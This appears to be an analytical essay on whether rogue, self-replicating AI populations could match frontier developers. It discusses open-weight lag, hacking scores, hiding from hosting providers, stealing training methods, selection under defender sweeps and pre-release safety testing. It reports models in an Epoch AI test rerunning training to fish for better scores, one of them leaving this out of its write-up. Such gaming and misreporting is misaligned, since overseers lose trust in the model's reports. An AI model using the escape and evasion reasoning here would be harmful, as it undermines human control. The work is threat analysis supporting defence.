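| Overall score, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months | AI Security Institute |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Visual and spatial reasoning, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
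| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Models small enough for consumer graphics chips, August 2025 | up to a year | Epoch AI |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that the shorter figures may understate the gap. Developers can prepare a model for public test questions, but a rogue population would mostly face situations that nobody had prepared it for. The gap also seems wider in hacking than in general ability. Kimi K3, which Raschka placed only 95 days behind overall, scored 32.2% in a British and American test in July, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

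L is therefore probably between two and ten months for a population with data-centre chips, and the best estimate for hacking is four to seven months. A population limited to consumer hardware could be up to a year behind. These figures are measured from a closed model's public release, but L starts when the developer has the capability, so any months the model spent inside the company before release should be added to them. Raschka points out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

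The lag between open-weight and closed models has not shrunk steadily enough to extrapolate. Dborin's trend line in *Prediction*, a post on a company blog, projected that the gap would close on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was at a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while the AI Security Institute's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 in July. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can manage doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but Dborin's failed projection relied on the same kind of extrapolation.

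The lag could also grow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. Forkast reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly training on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If open-weight developers rely on such copying and closed developers find a way to stop it, a rogue population would wait longer for its next upgrade. Governments could also restrict open releases, though Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban in the summer and decided against it.

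### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

An open-weight developer could try to hold back only a model's hacking ability and publish the rest. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3.

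The cuts removed 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points the model would otherwise have gained, or about a sixth. The weights of the two models came out a little over three months apart. If progress was steady over that time, the cuts cancelled about 17 days of it. The last points on a test are usually the hardest to gain, so a month might be a fairer estimate.

A rogue population could also switch to a different model. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. One company's restraint has little effect on L if a competitor publishes a slightly better model.

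The released version was still very good at hacking. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it performed about as well as Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. The lag from June to November was about five months, so even after the cuts it stayed within the range the institute had measured in July.

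Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model might hinder rogue systems more than training the model to refuse harmful requests. A few hours of training can remove the refusals, but adding the missing knowledge requires finding the material and training the model on it. But much of a model's hacking ability is ordinary software skill, and a developer that removed it would lose most of the model's commercial value.

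### Keeping and sharing notes

An AI agent's notes are tiny compared with a model. The text files that define an agent in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, come to about 50 kilobytes. With a long history and a to-do list, they might reach a megabyte. A model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up a terabyte, a million times as much.

Agents that spread by copying only these files are the personality self-replicators described earlier. Copying the files takes about a second, and leading models could already set up the software around them in early 2026. Money is more of an obstacle, because someone has to pay for the server and the queries to a hosted model. Some hosting is free, though, and some owners leave their agents with a payment card.

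Shared notes can improve a whole population quickly. A member that learns which hosting companies check their customers' identities can tell the others in seconds, without any change to their weights. The notes also remain usable if the population switches to a different model, since any language model can read them.

These methods cannot make up for much that the model lacks. For example, coding mistakes held back the worm that Guan and colleagues built. A shared record of what had worked would help it with similar machines, but its success on each new kind of machine would still depend on the model's own skill.

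The volume of notes is also a problem. If 10,000 members each wrote one kilobyte a day, they would produce 10 megabytes a day, or about 2.5 million tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in one million tokens at once, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Within half a day the population would have written more than any member could read at once, so some members would have to sort the notes. False notes would spread as easily as true ones, and defenders who found the shared store could add false notes to it.

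In the spring of 2026, people who had studied personality self-replicators expected them to do little serious harm that year. Open-weight models were too weak at long tasks, so the agents depended on a few companies that could cut them off. Mozilla's figures suggest that this protection has since weakened. By those figures, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, can complete about half of tasks that take a person 12 hours, and open-weight models reach a given task length about four months after commercial ones. Open-weight models would therefore have matched Opus 4.6 on task length around June. An agent with enough chips may no longer need a commercial model for such work, although one running on a free server still would.

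### Light further training

Fine-tuning starts from a finished model and adjusts its weights with a small set of examples. A common rule of thumb for the cost is six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token of training text. For a model with 30 billion parameters and 100 million tokens, that makes

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations.

An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so the job takes about 12.5 chip-hours and costs $30 to $50. Training needs more memory than running the model, and most first attempts go wrong, so a more realistic estimate is a few hundred dollars, which even a small rogue population could afford.

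For this money it could remove a model's refusals or teach it a narrow routine. Larger gains cost more. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much further training can achieve. Moonshot AI describes it as Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", meaning more training after the initial pretraining. Without the cuts, that training would have raised the hacking score from 33.3% to 90.5%. But it was a large effort, in which Moonshot trained the model on hundreds of kinds of task and reworked much of its infrastructure. The gains were also uneven, and the score on the company's test of long coding projects rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%. It is unclear how much of the improvement in hacking a small budget would buy.

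A lack of practice could hold back a rogue population more than the price of chips. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly and that can be scored reliably. A developer can build thousands of machines for its models to practise breaking into. A rogue population could build some too, or it could learn from real break-ins, where the outcome provides the score. But if one real attempt in a thousand succeeds, collecting 10,000 successes takes ten million attempts, and each one gives defenders something to notice.

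The results also go out of date, because adjusted weights fit only the model they came from. Kimi K3 was Moonshot's best open-weight model for little more than three months. A population that had tuned it would have to choose between keeping its adjustments and moving to the stronger successor. If it had saved the examples, it could repeat the training on the new model in a few days, provided that model was still small enough for it to train.

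### Selection among variants

Selection could improve a population without any member planning it, but only if members differ (variation), copies resemble the system that made them (inheritance), and some variants leave more copies than others (unequal reproduction). If all members were identical, there would be nothing to select. If every new copy started from the original settings, a useful change would disappear with the member that made it. If all variants spread equally well, their shares would change only by chance.

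AI systems could meet all three conditions. A weight file can be copied exactly, so inheritance is more accurate than in any animal, but exact copying creates no variation. Variation would come from edited notes, further training and members running different models. Unlike animals, members could also take useful changes from unrelated members. These changes would then spread faster than the systems that first made them could multiply, which makes selection harder to distinguish from sharing notes. Most edits could still be harmful, in which case many lineages would die out.

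The 2026 experiments offer only a glimpse of evolvable AI, meaning systems that meet these conditions. They showed copying over several generations, up to seven in Guan and colleagues' worm, which is very few for selection to act on. Over seven generations, a variant that produced 2% more copies per generation than the others would grow from 1% of a population to about 1.15%.

The speed of selection depends mostly on how much losses differ between variants. Suppose defenders hold a population steady, with most variants adding 10% a week and losing 10%. A rare variant that also adds 10% but loses only 8% would need about 232 weeks, or four and a half years, to grow from 1% of the population to half. Frontier developers would have released many new models by then.

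Now suppose that defenders sweep through 1,000 members, of which ten happen to hide well. The sweep removes 90% of the ordinary members and 10% of the hidden ones, leaving 99 ordinary and nine hidden. A second sweep leaves about ten and eight. The well-hidden variant has gone from 1% to 45% of the population, much as antibiotics can leave resistant bacteria behind. But only 18 members remain, and a population that small may die out by itself if its members depend on one another. The danger comes if defenders stop at that point and the survivors multiply.

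Selection of this kind rewards the ability to spread rather than general ability. A small model that fits on one chip can multiply on machines where a stronger model won't run. A variant that earns money and avoids attention may leave more copies than one that spends its income on research. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, 70% of the rogue AIs do nothing but earn money, partly because this lets them multiply faster. The scenario has 100,000 of them running by November 2026, which was far too early, but its reasoning about which kind would dominate doesn't depend on the date.

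More worryingly, selection could spread a tendency to replicate unprompted through a rogue population. The AI Security Institute has not seen this tendency in its tests, and developers almost never see it. But if a few systems acquired it through a careless instruction or a stray edit, their copies would have it too, and systems without it would leave no copies. The tendency could therefore become common without any system getting smarter.

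### Turchin's argument

Turchin argues in *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* that an escaped AI has three conflicting tasks: hiding, improving itself to gain an advantage over other AIs, and gathering resources such as money and computing power. A large training run would expose it. Gathering resources takes time from self-improvement and makes the AI more visible. It could alternate between the three tasks, but this takes longer than improving with unlimited computing power, and every other AI project advances in the meantime. Turchin compares the escaped AI to a start-up that also has to conceal its owners and its purpose. He thinks an ambitious AI would do better to stay inside a large company and pretend to be loyal to the owner.

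A reader replied that secret training runs are easy, since outsiders don't know the details of training runs at several small AI companies. Turchin answered that whoever rents out the data centre presumably knows the customer, which seems right for large runs. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. A population with 10,000 H100s, working at the speed assumed above, would need about 190 days to match that, with every chip in one well-connected cluster and none used to earn money. The models it could download for free would also have improved during that time.

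The argument is much weaker against the cheaper routes. Downloading a model barely conflicts with hiding, because anyone may do it and the visible training happens at a legitimate company. But the population must also run the model, and a copy that needs three eight-chip servers is harder to pay for and conceal than one that needs a single chip. A population that puts hiding first will therefore tend to use smaller models and accept a longer lag.

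A member of a rogue population that never contacts the others is hard to trace, but it can learn only from notes on its own experience. Fine-tuning on a few rented chips looks like any small customer's work, although gathering the practice data may not. A training run as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro's further training would be conspicuous in the way Turchin describes.

With selection, no member has to balance the three jobs, because the compromise that spreads best becomes the most common in the population. That compromise may include very little self-improvement. Selection also needs many members and many losses, and a population that large is hard to overlook even if each member hides well.

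Turchin is therefore persuasive that a rogue population would struggle to overtake the developers. But he assumes that it needs an advantage over other AIs to achieve anything. That holds for taking over the world, but much less for hacking a hospital, where a population six months behind Anthropic only needs to be ahead of the hospital's defences.

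## Who would exploit a new training method first

A rogue population can download any open-weight model that a company publishes, but a new learning paradigm is harder to get because at first only a few people know how to use it. The optimists expect frontier developers to be the first to make full use of each new paradigm. This takes five steps: discovering the method, trying it in small experiments, scaling it up, building the systems that run the resulting model, and gathering experience from its use. Developers have an advantage at every step, but it is much larger at some than at others.

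### The five steps

Developers begin the search with researchers, unpublished results (including failures) and many AI agents, none of which a rogue population can download. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents in OpenAI's research organisation do 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour. A researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day, at the prices outside customers pay. At the cloud prices used earlier, a rogue population with 10,000 H100s would spend $600,000 to $960,000 a day on chips. Its whole budget would support only about a hundred researchers using tokens at that rate, and its agents would run on open-weight models some months behind OpenAI's.

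Small experiments are much more affordable. A trial that takes 40 H100-hours costs $100 to $160, and a rogue population could run thousands of these trials. But methods that work on a small model often fail on a larger one, so researchers also need bigger trials. OpenRSI, a project that sets AI agents realistic model-building tasks, puts one sample pretraining task at 18,432 H100-hours per run. A single cluster of 10,000 chips could finish that in under two hours. Chips that train a model together need to exchange results constantly over fast links, but a rogue population's chips would more likely sit in rented eight-chip servers at many different companies. One of those servers working alone would need 96 days per run.

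Developers have their greatest advantage in scaling up. The earlier estimate that a rogue population would need 190 days to match GPT-5's training assumed that it had one well-connected cluster and used it for nothing else. Large runs also fail in ways that small ones don't. A developer can afford to start again after a failed run, but a population that had stopped earning money for half a year to make one attempt probably could not.

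A rogue population can run the finished model more easily than a company can, because the population has no customers to serve. But it has to send the new weights to its members. Sending a model the size of Kimi K3 takes about three hours, so replacing all the weights every day would generate a lot of conspicuous traffic. The population could instead send an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model. An adapter 1% of the model's size would arrive in about two minutes.

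A developer could also have more experience to train on. Suppose it has 500 million users who each hold one conversation a day. To gather as much, 10,000 rogue agents would each have to complete 50,000 tasks a day. This comparison somewhat overstates the developer's advantage, because most of those conversations are about homework or office work, and privacy rules bar training on many of them. Nearly all of the rogue agents' experience would involve the skills they need, such as breaking into systems and staying hidden.

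### Cheaper training helps both sides

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) show in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that falling costs only partly erode the leaders' advantage. They study compute efficiency, which is the performance gained per dollar spent on training. It rises when chips of the same speed become cheaper and when better algorithms get the same result from less computation.

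Greater compute efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more actors can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which helps the biggest spenders as much as anyone. They reach each new capability first, and by the time smaller actors reach it, the biggest spenders have more capable models.

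Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for image classification halved every nine months and that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years. Together, these trends would halve the cost of a given result every 6.5 months. Suppose that a capability costs $1 billion to train today and that a developer spends that much on each large run. A rogue population with 400 times fewer chips can spend $2.5 million per run.

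| Years from now | Cost of training X | What the developer's $1 billion buys, at today's prices | What the population's $2.5 million buys, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $2.5 million |
| 1 | $281 million | $3.6 billion | $8.9 million |
| 2 | $79 million | $12.7 billion | $32 million |
| 3 | $22 million | $45 billion | $113 million |
| 4 | $6.2 million | $161 billion | $403 million |
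| 5 | $1.7 million | $575 billion | $1.4 billion |

The population can afford X after about 4.7 years, when the developer is training models that would have cost $400 billion at the start. In general, if costs halve every T months and the developer can spend R times as much as the population, the lag is

L = T × log₂ R

which here comes to 6.5 × log₂ 400, or about 56 months. The result is not very sensitive to R. If the developer could spend 40 times as much, the lag would be 35 months, and if it could spend 4,000 times as much, 78 months.

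Now suppose that a new paradigm makes all training 100 times cheaper overnight, and that everybody learns how it works. The developer moves on to models that would have cost $100 billion, and its lead at the frontier is still 56 months. But X now costs $10 million, only four times what the population can spend. The cost has to halve twice more to close that gap, which takes 13 months, so the population gets X more than three years sooner. For a hospital whose defences X can defeat, when the population gets X matters more than how far ahead the developer is by then.

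Pilz and colleagues assume that spending stays constant, that everyone can use every efficiency gain, and that actors have only the models they train themselves. They point out that companies have raised their spending quickly and keep some discoveries secret, both of which would lengthen the lag. The last assumption, however, makes the lag look much too long, because once somebody releases a model's weights, a rogue population can download the model instead of training its own. A lag of years therefore applies only to capabilities that nobody has released in an open-weight model. For other capabilities, the open-weight lag of a few months is the better guide.

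The lead can also shrink because extra performance stops being useful. Computers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and a larger budget now barely improves on that. Once the leaders reach such a performance ceiling, they stop gaining while everyone else keeps catching up. A hacking model would reach the ceiling if it could find every flaw in a given program. Developers might still defend well at that point by running many more copies of an equally good model. Pilz and colleagues expect even a slim lead to be valuable when two sides compete directly, as in algorithmic trading. Computer security is only partly like that, because a mediocre attacker can still use a flaw that nobody has fixed.

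### What AI systems can invent on their own

A rogue population would have to do its own research, so the best evidence on discovery comes from AI systems working without human help. In a fairly direct test, Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

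Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to improve their scores by luck. Fable 5 said this was done "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats.

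More computing power might not have helped much, because these models were poor judges of their own results. If the GPUs were H100s, a rogue population with 10,000 of them could supply 3,000 GPU-hours every 18 minutes and make 80 such attempts a day, but it would still have to work out which of the 80 methods were any good. At Epoch AI, people checked the claims and threw out the bad ones. A rogue population with no reliable checker could spread a useless method to all its members.

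By the time Epoch AI finished its test, newer models had come out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but it did not match the original. Fable 5 did not match it either, even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper, so the models had trouble implementing the method as well as inventing it. Epoch AI tested only one method, and a different one might have been easier to find.

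A second test from October makes AI models look far better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. The model plans each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one every time, carries it out. The test has eight research problems, on topics such as choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models, and allows 40 H100-hours per attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared 20 AI models with the best expert on each. A model that reaches the expert's score in half the computing time gets a multiplier of 2.

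Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), up from 0.84 for Opus 4.8 and 0.03 for GPT-4. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per attempt, while an expert cost $9,123. The quality of the final results improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

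The same generation of models beat the experts on TasteVal and failed badly on the other test partly because TasteVal supplies the problem and a quick, accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. TasteVal also doesn't require invention. An AI labelled 540 of the models' final submissions for originality and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The best ones mostly combined known techniques. None of the experts invented anything either, so the results don't show that people are better at invention. Forty chip-hours may be too little for either to invent something.

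These results suggest how much a rogue population would lose by relying on older models for its research. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind and the multiplier doubles every three months, the population would get 2.5 to 5 times less from each chip-hour. It would also have 400 times fewer chips. Multiplying the two numbers would exaggerate the gap, because TasteVal runs experiments one after another, while a larger cluster mostly allows more experiments at once, which is less useful than more rounds of learning from results.

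Other tests suggest that AI systems are good at engineering but weak at open-ended research. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports results on 45 research tasks, each with a working baseline and a best possible score. GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest of 13 models, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap between the baseline and the best possible score, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on the pretraining tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveyed the field and found no established case of AI that reliably improves itself at an accelerating rate.

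So for now, a rogue population would probably have to get its training paradigms from other people. That could change quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost five points higher on RSI Bench than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about a month earlier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Developers will be the first to have models that can invent good training methods, and will be able to run far more of them. But a rogue population that had a model of the same quality a few months later could start inventing methods too.

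### Continual learning as a contest

Rogue systems have a better chance with continual learning than with any method that depends on one huge training run. A developer's main strength here is pooling what its copies learn. If one copy of a model finds a better way to repair a certain kind of software fault, the developer can pass the improvement to every other copy. Some companies already do this quickly where mistakes do little harm. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, has used data from live use to update its coding model as often as every five hours.

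Pooling lessons gets harder as they become more general. It is often unclear what a model should learn from a conversation, and training on everything can damage abilities it already has. Some users will also try to teach it something harmful. A developer has to deal with these problems before an update reaches millions of people, while a rogue population can apply an update straight away and see what happens.

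Exploiting a new training method may not take many chips. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that retrains a model during use on two H100s, one to run the model and one to train it. They had another AI try to talk a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, into breaking its instructions, and the attacker changed its approach as the model improved. The model kept to its instructions 27% of the time before training and 75% of the time after learning from 100 scenarios with SDPO, the method that Epoch AI's agents had failed to invent. Showing it examples of earlier conversations without changing its weights left it at 24%.

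A rogue population could easily afford the same hardware, but it would have more trouble reproducing the conditions, in which an automatic checker scored the model's responses and the researchers adjusted the training settings by hand. For example, a rogue agent that tries to deceive a hosting company may learn only that its account has stopped working, not which of its actions gave it away.

Learning without review can also harm the rogue population. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series of forum posts, describes how an agent that learns on the job could pick up habits its developer never intended, or rethink its goals and pass the new ones to other copies through shared memory. The post is about developers' agents, but the same could happen in a rogue population. If its members learned different things and developed different goals, they might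 stop cooperating. In a population that depends on cooperation, the number of members still working together could then fall below the critical size, even if no members were lost.

According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents that can change without limit in ways nobody can read. The post describes a plausible alternative in which companies keep their strongest learning agents mostly in-house and share them only with trusted partners on difficult research problems. Everyone else would get frozen snapshots, as often as the company could evaluate them thoroughly. If a company took a snapshot every six weeks and spent two weeks evaluating it, customers would use a version two to eight weeks behind the internal one. Provided two weeks is long enough, this delay would be short compared with the lag of open-weight models.

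This expectation assumes that open-source competitors put no pressure on the companies and that regulators don't object to a large gap between internal and public systems. The first assumption looks doubtful, because the same writers expect open-source agents that learn without limits once continual learning is widespread. If those agents turned out to be much more useful, other companies might feel they had to release something similar. The writers say they are unsure how likely the whole scenario is.

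Developers would probably still stay ahead in general ability, since they have far more experience to pool and can afford to retrain large models on it. A rogue population could adapt faster to a particular obstacle, such as a new identity check at a hosting company, because its members would not have to wait for the next snapshot. Such learning may be enough to help a population survive, but not to catch up with the frontier.

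### If the next paradigm needs very little computing power

So far the developers' advantage has depended largely on chips. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that the next paradigm might need very few. He doesn't believe language models will ever be able to found and run a large company unaided, and he expects a very different learning algorithm, more like the brain's, to replace them. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the brain, whose design must be simple enough to fit in our small genome. It evolved for life on the savannah, yet people have used it to invent computers and rockets.

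Byrnes guesses that something like one gaming graphics card would be enough to train an AI of this kind from scratch and run it at human level and speed. That is a thousandth of the computing power that companies were using to train language models in 2022. Once the approach had shown real promise, he thinks reaching superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at practically everything, would take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research. Tens of thousands of actors around the world could then train one. A rogue population with 10,000 H100s, or even a hundred, could easily be among them.

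In that case the formula for L stops being useful, because it assumes the population has to wait until it can afford the training. If everyone can afford it from the start, the lag is the time the population takes to learn the method. L could even be negative. Byrnes thinks a superintelligence could escape onto the internet before anyone had deployed the new kind of AI, in which case a rogue system would have the capability before any frontier developer did.

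One objection is that somebody would have found such a powerful algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare when so much money is at stake, but gives a few examples of simple ideas that people missed for years, such as putting wheels on suitcases.

Byrnes expected language models to remain useful research tools, much like a good search engine, rather than find the new paradigm themselves. That prediction looks less certain now that the best models can beat experts at planning experiments, but the models in Epoch AI's study did badly at inventing even one modest training method.

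Sceptics add that neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its core algorithm, if it has one. That failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because computing power on the brain's scale has only recently become cheap. One rough estimate puts the computation in a human lifetime at 3 × 10²³ operations, which 10,000 H100s could do in about 21 hours at the speed assumed earlier. Very few researchers could have tried anything like that a decade ago.

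Even if Byrnes is right, a developer with 400 times as many chips could still run 400 times as many copies of the new system, or train larger versions. Whether that would be enough depends on how soon the developer started. Byrnes expects less than two years between the first promising results and superintelligence, so a delay of a few months could be decisive.

### Published and stolen methods

Byrnes expects the crucial ideas to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find. Some useful ideas already come from such work. In 2024 a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible produced Muon, a training algorithm that cut training time by 21%, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. Fallah and colleagues ran SDPO on two H100s only months after its inventors published it. A rogue population could read the same papers on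 the day they came out.

Once a method is published, a rogue population no longer has to discover it, but the other four steps remain. Developers can read the paper too, and test the method at full scale while the population is still running small trials. The paper may also leave out much of what makes the method work, which could be one reason Fable 5 fell short even with the text of the SDPO paper. Published code would help a rogue population more than a published description, because its agents would have fewer details to get wrong.

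Developers often keep their best methods secret, but a method is much easier to steal than a model, because the weights take up terabytes while the code for a training method might fit in an email. An AI agent could steal one. If agents do several times as much work as the people in OpenAI's research organisation, many of them must handle unpublished code and results. A rogue population that started with one of these agents could have the developer's latest ideas in its notes, even if it couldn't take the weights and had to run on an open-weight model.

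Continual learning would make this problem worse if agents kept their lessons as text. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* generally favours text because people can read it and delete whatever looks dangerous. But an agent could take everything it has learned with it, as personality self-replicators do. Developers could limit the damage by letting each agent see only the project it is working on, though they would lose some of the benefit of pooling lessons.

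A stolen method also loses value over time, because the developer would keep making discoveries after the theft. If the method needed a large training run, the population still couldn't afford to use it. Theft would help most with methods that are secret and cheap to use, such as a better way of learning from a few examples.

### Learning that has to wait for the outside world

Chips can speed up training on text that people have already written, but they cannot shorten the wait for real-world responses, such as a bank's reply to an email. *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* makes this point about language models, which can train on past human knowledge much faster than they can gather new experience. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise mentions that the need for data from real-world experiments could slow AI progress even if agents became good researchers.

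Suppose AI systems can improve at some task only by trying it and seeing how people respond, and each response takes a week. A developer and a rogue population would then both get 52 rounds of learning a year. The developer could use its extra chips to make 400 times as many attempts in each round, but it would learn much the same thing from many of them. Its lead would therefore be smaller than with a training method where a bigger cluster produces a better model.

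The rogue population might even be ahead at crime, because a developer cannot defraud real companies to find out what works. The developer can build simulations, and these may be realistic enough for practising break-ins to computers, because a copy of a server behaves much like the original. Simulated people are probably less realistic, so an agent that had practised only on them might not anticipate how a real accounts department handles a suspicious invoice.

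But defenders can learn from the same attacks. Every fraudulent email leaves a record with the company that received it, and a large email provider sees attempts from many criminals at once. A developer that could train on all those records would have more experience of fraud than any single rogue population, but the companies would have to share them first. Pilz and colleagues point out that AI defences may also need access to sensitive networks or private messages, and permission to act without a person approving each decision. Few companies would allow that before they had good reason to trust the system.

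## What a developer must do before releasing a defensive system

A developer has to give companies good reason to trust an AI system before they let it read their messages and change their network settings, while a rogue population doesn't have to convince anyone. The developer's greater supply of hardware might seem to make up for this, since the side with more resources can do whatever the smaller side does on a larger scale.

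Christiano (2019) made this idea precise in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with the wrong aims could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous strategy to gain similar influence. The name comes from an argument that the second player cannot have a winning strategy in games where an extra move never hurts, because the first player could adopt it too. If the assumption holds, influence ends up roughly proportional to resources. A developer with 400 times as many chips as a rogue population could then divide them into 400 groups, have each group do what the population does, and gain about 400 times the influence.

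Christiano offered this as a premise for other arguments, and readers soon found weak points. Wei Dai replied that an AI system that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, such as failing to understand a clever strategy, and would then lose to a system that needs nobody's approval. Christiano answered that the user's wish could be broad, such as making money while keeping the user in control of it. Dai objected that the case for safety seemed to rely on narrow instructions, like fixing one bug, while the case for competitiveness relied on broad ones. Developers of defensive systems face the same choice, because a system that asks before each change is easier to trust but slower.

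Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do most of what people can.) He argues that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would in many scenarios fail to stop out-of-control ones, because attacking is often easier than defending, defenders have limited resources, and people would not trust even a good AGI enough to let it act freely. He adds that responsible owners would be reluctant to use one aggressively. Byrnes doubts that better cyber security or global coordination would solve this, and the remedies he considers feasible are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI.

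He is writing about AI far more advanced than today's, but the point about trust already applies. The law also restricts defenders. A developer that broke into a stranger's router to remove a worm would usually be committing a crime.

Copying the rogue population's strategy therefore fails wherever that strategy depends on acting before testing.

### Six stages and how long they take

Before a release, a developer tests what a model can do and how it behaves, builds safeguards against misuse, secures the weights, lets outsiders examine the model, and widens access in steps. The fullest accounts of how long this takes come from the companies themselves, mainly OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview.

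| Stage | Failure it should prevent | Time in a 2026 case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Releasing a strong hacking tool with safeguards built for a weaker one | 25 days from first warning to verdict (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Alignment tests | A model that exceeds its instructions or misreports its work | 24 hours before wide internal use (Mythos Preview) |
| Safeguards against misuse | Customers using the model for attacks | About nine weeks (Mythos Preview to Fable 5) |
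| Security of weights and training | Theft of the model, or its escape | A two-week pause, longer for the largest runs (OpenAI) |
| Outside review | Faults that the developer misses or would rather not find | Up to 30 days under a voluntary US scheme |
| Staged access | Attackers getting the model as soon as defenders do | Days (GPT-6 Astra) to nine weeks (Mythos-class models) |

The stages overlap, so their times can't simply be added up. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in Astra. The first organisations were due to get the model on 3 September, 27 days later. Within that time, OpenAI reached its verdict on hacking ability, improved the safeguards and restarted the last big training run.

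### Testing what a model can do

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as critical if, for example, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at that level.

OpenAI ran several rounds of tests to reach this verdict. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both.

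More computing power would have shortened only part of this work. People had to choose the flaws, build the test and judge the results, and the company then had to report the new flaws to the software's maintainers. A new test is also useful only briefly, because the next model may train on data that contains the answers.

### Testing how a model behaves

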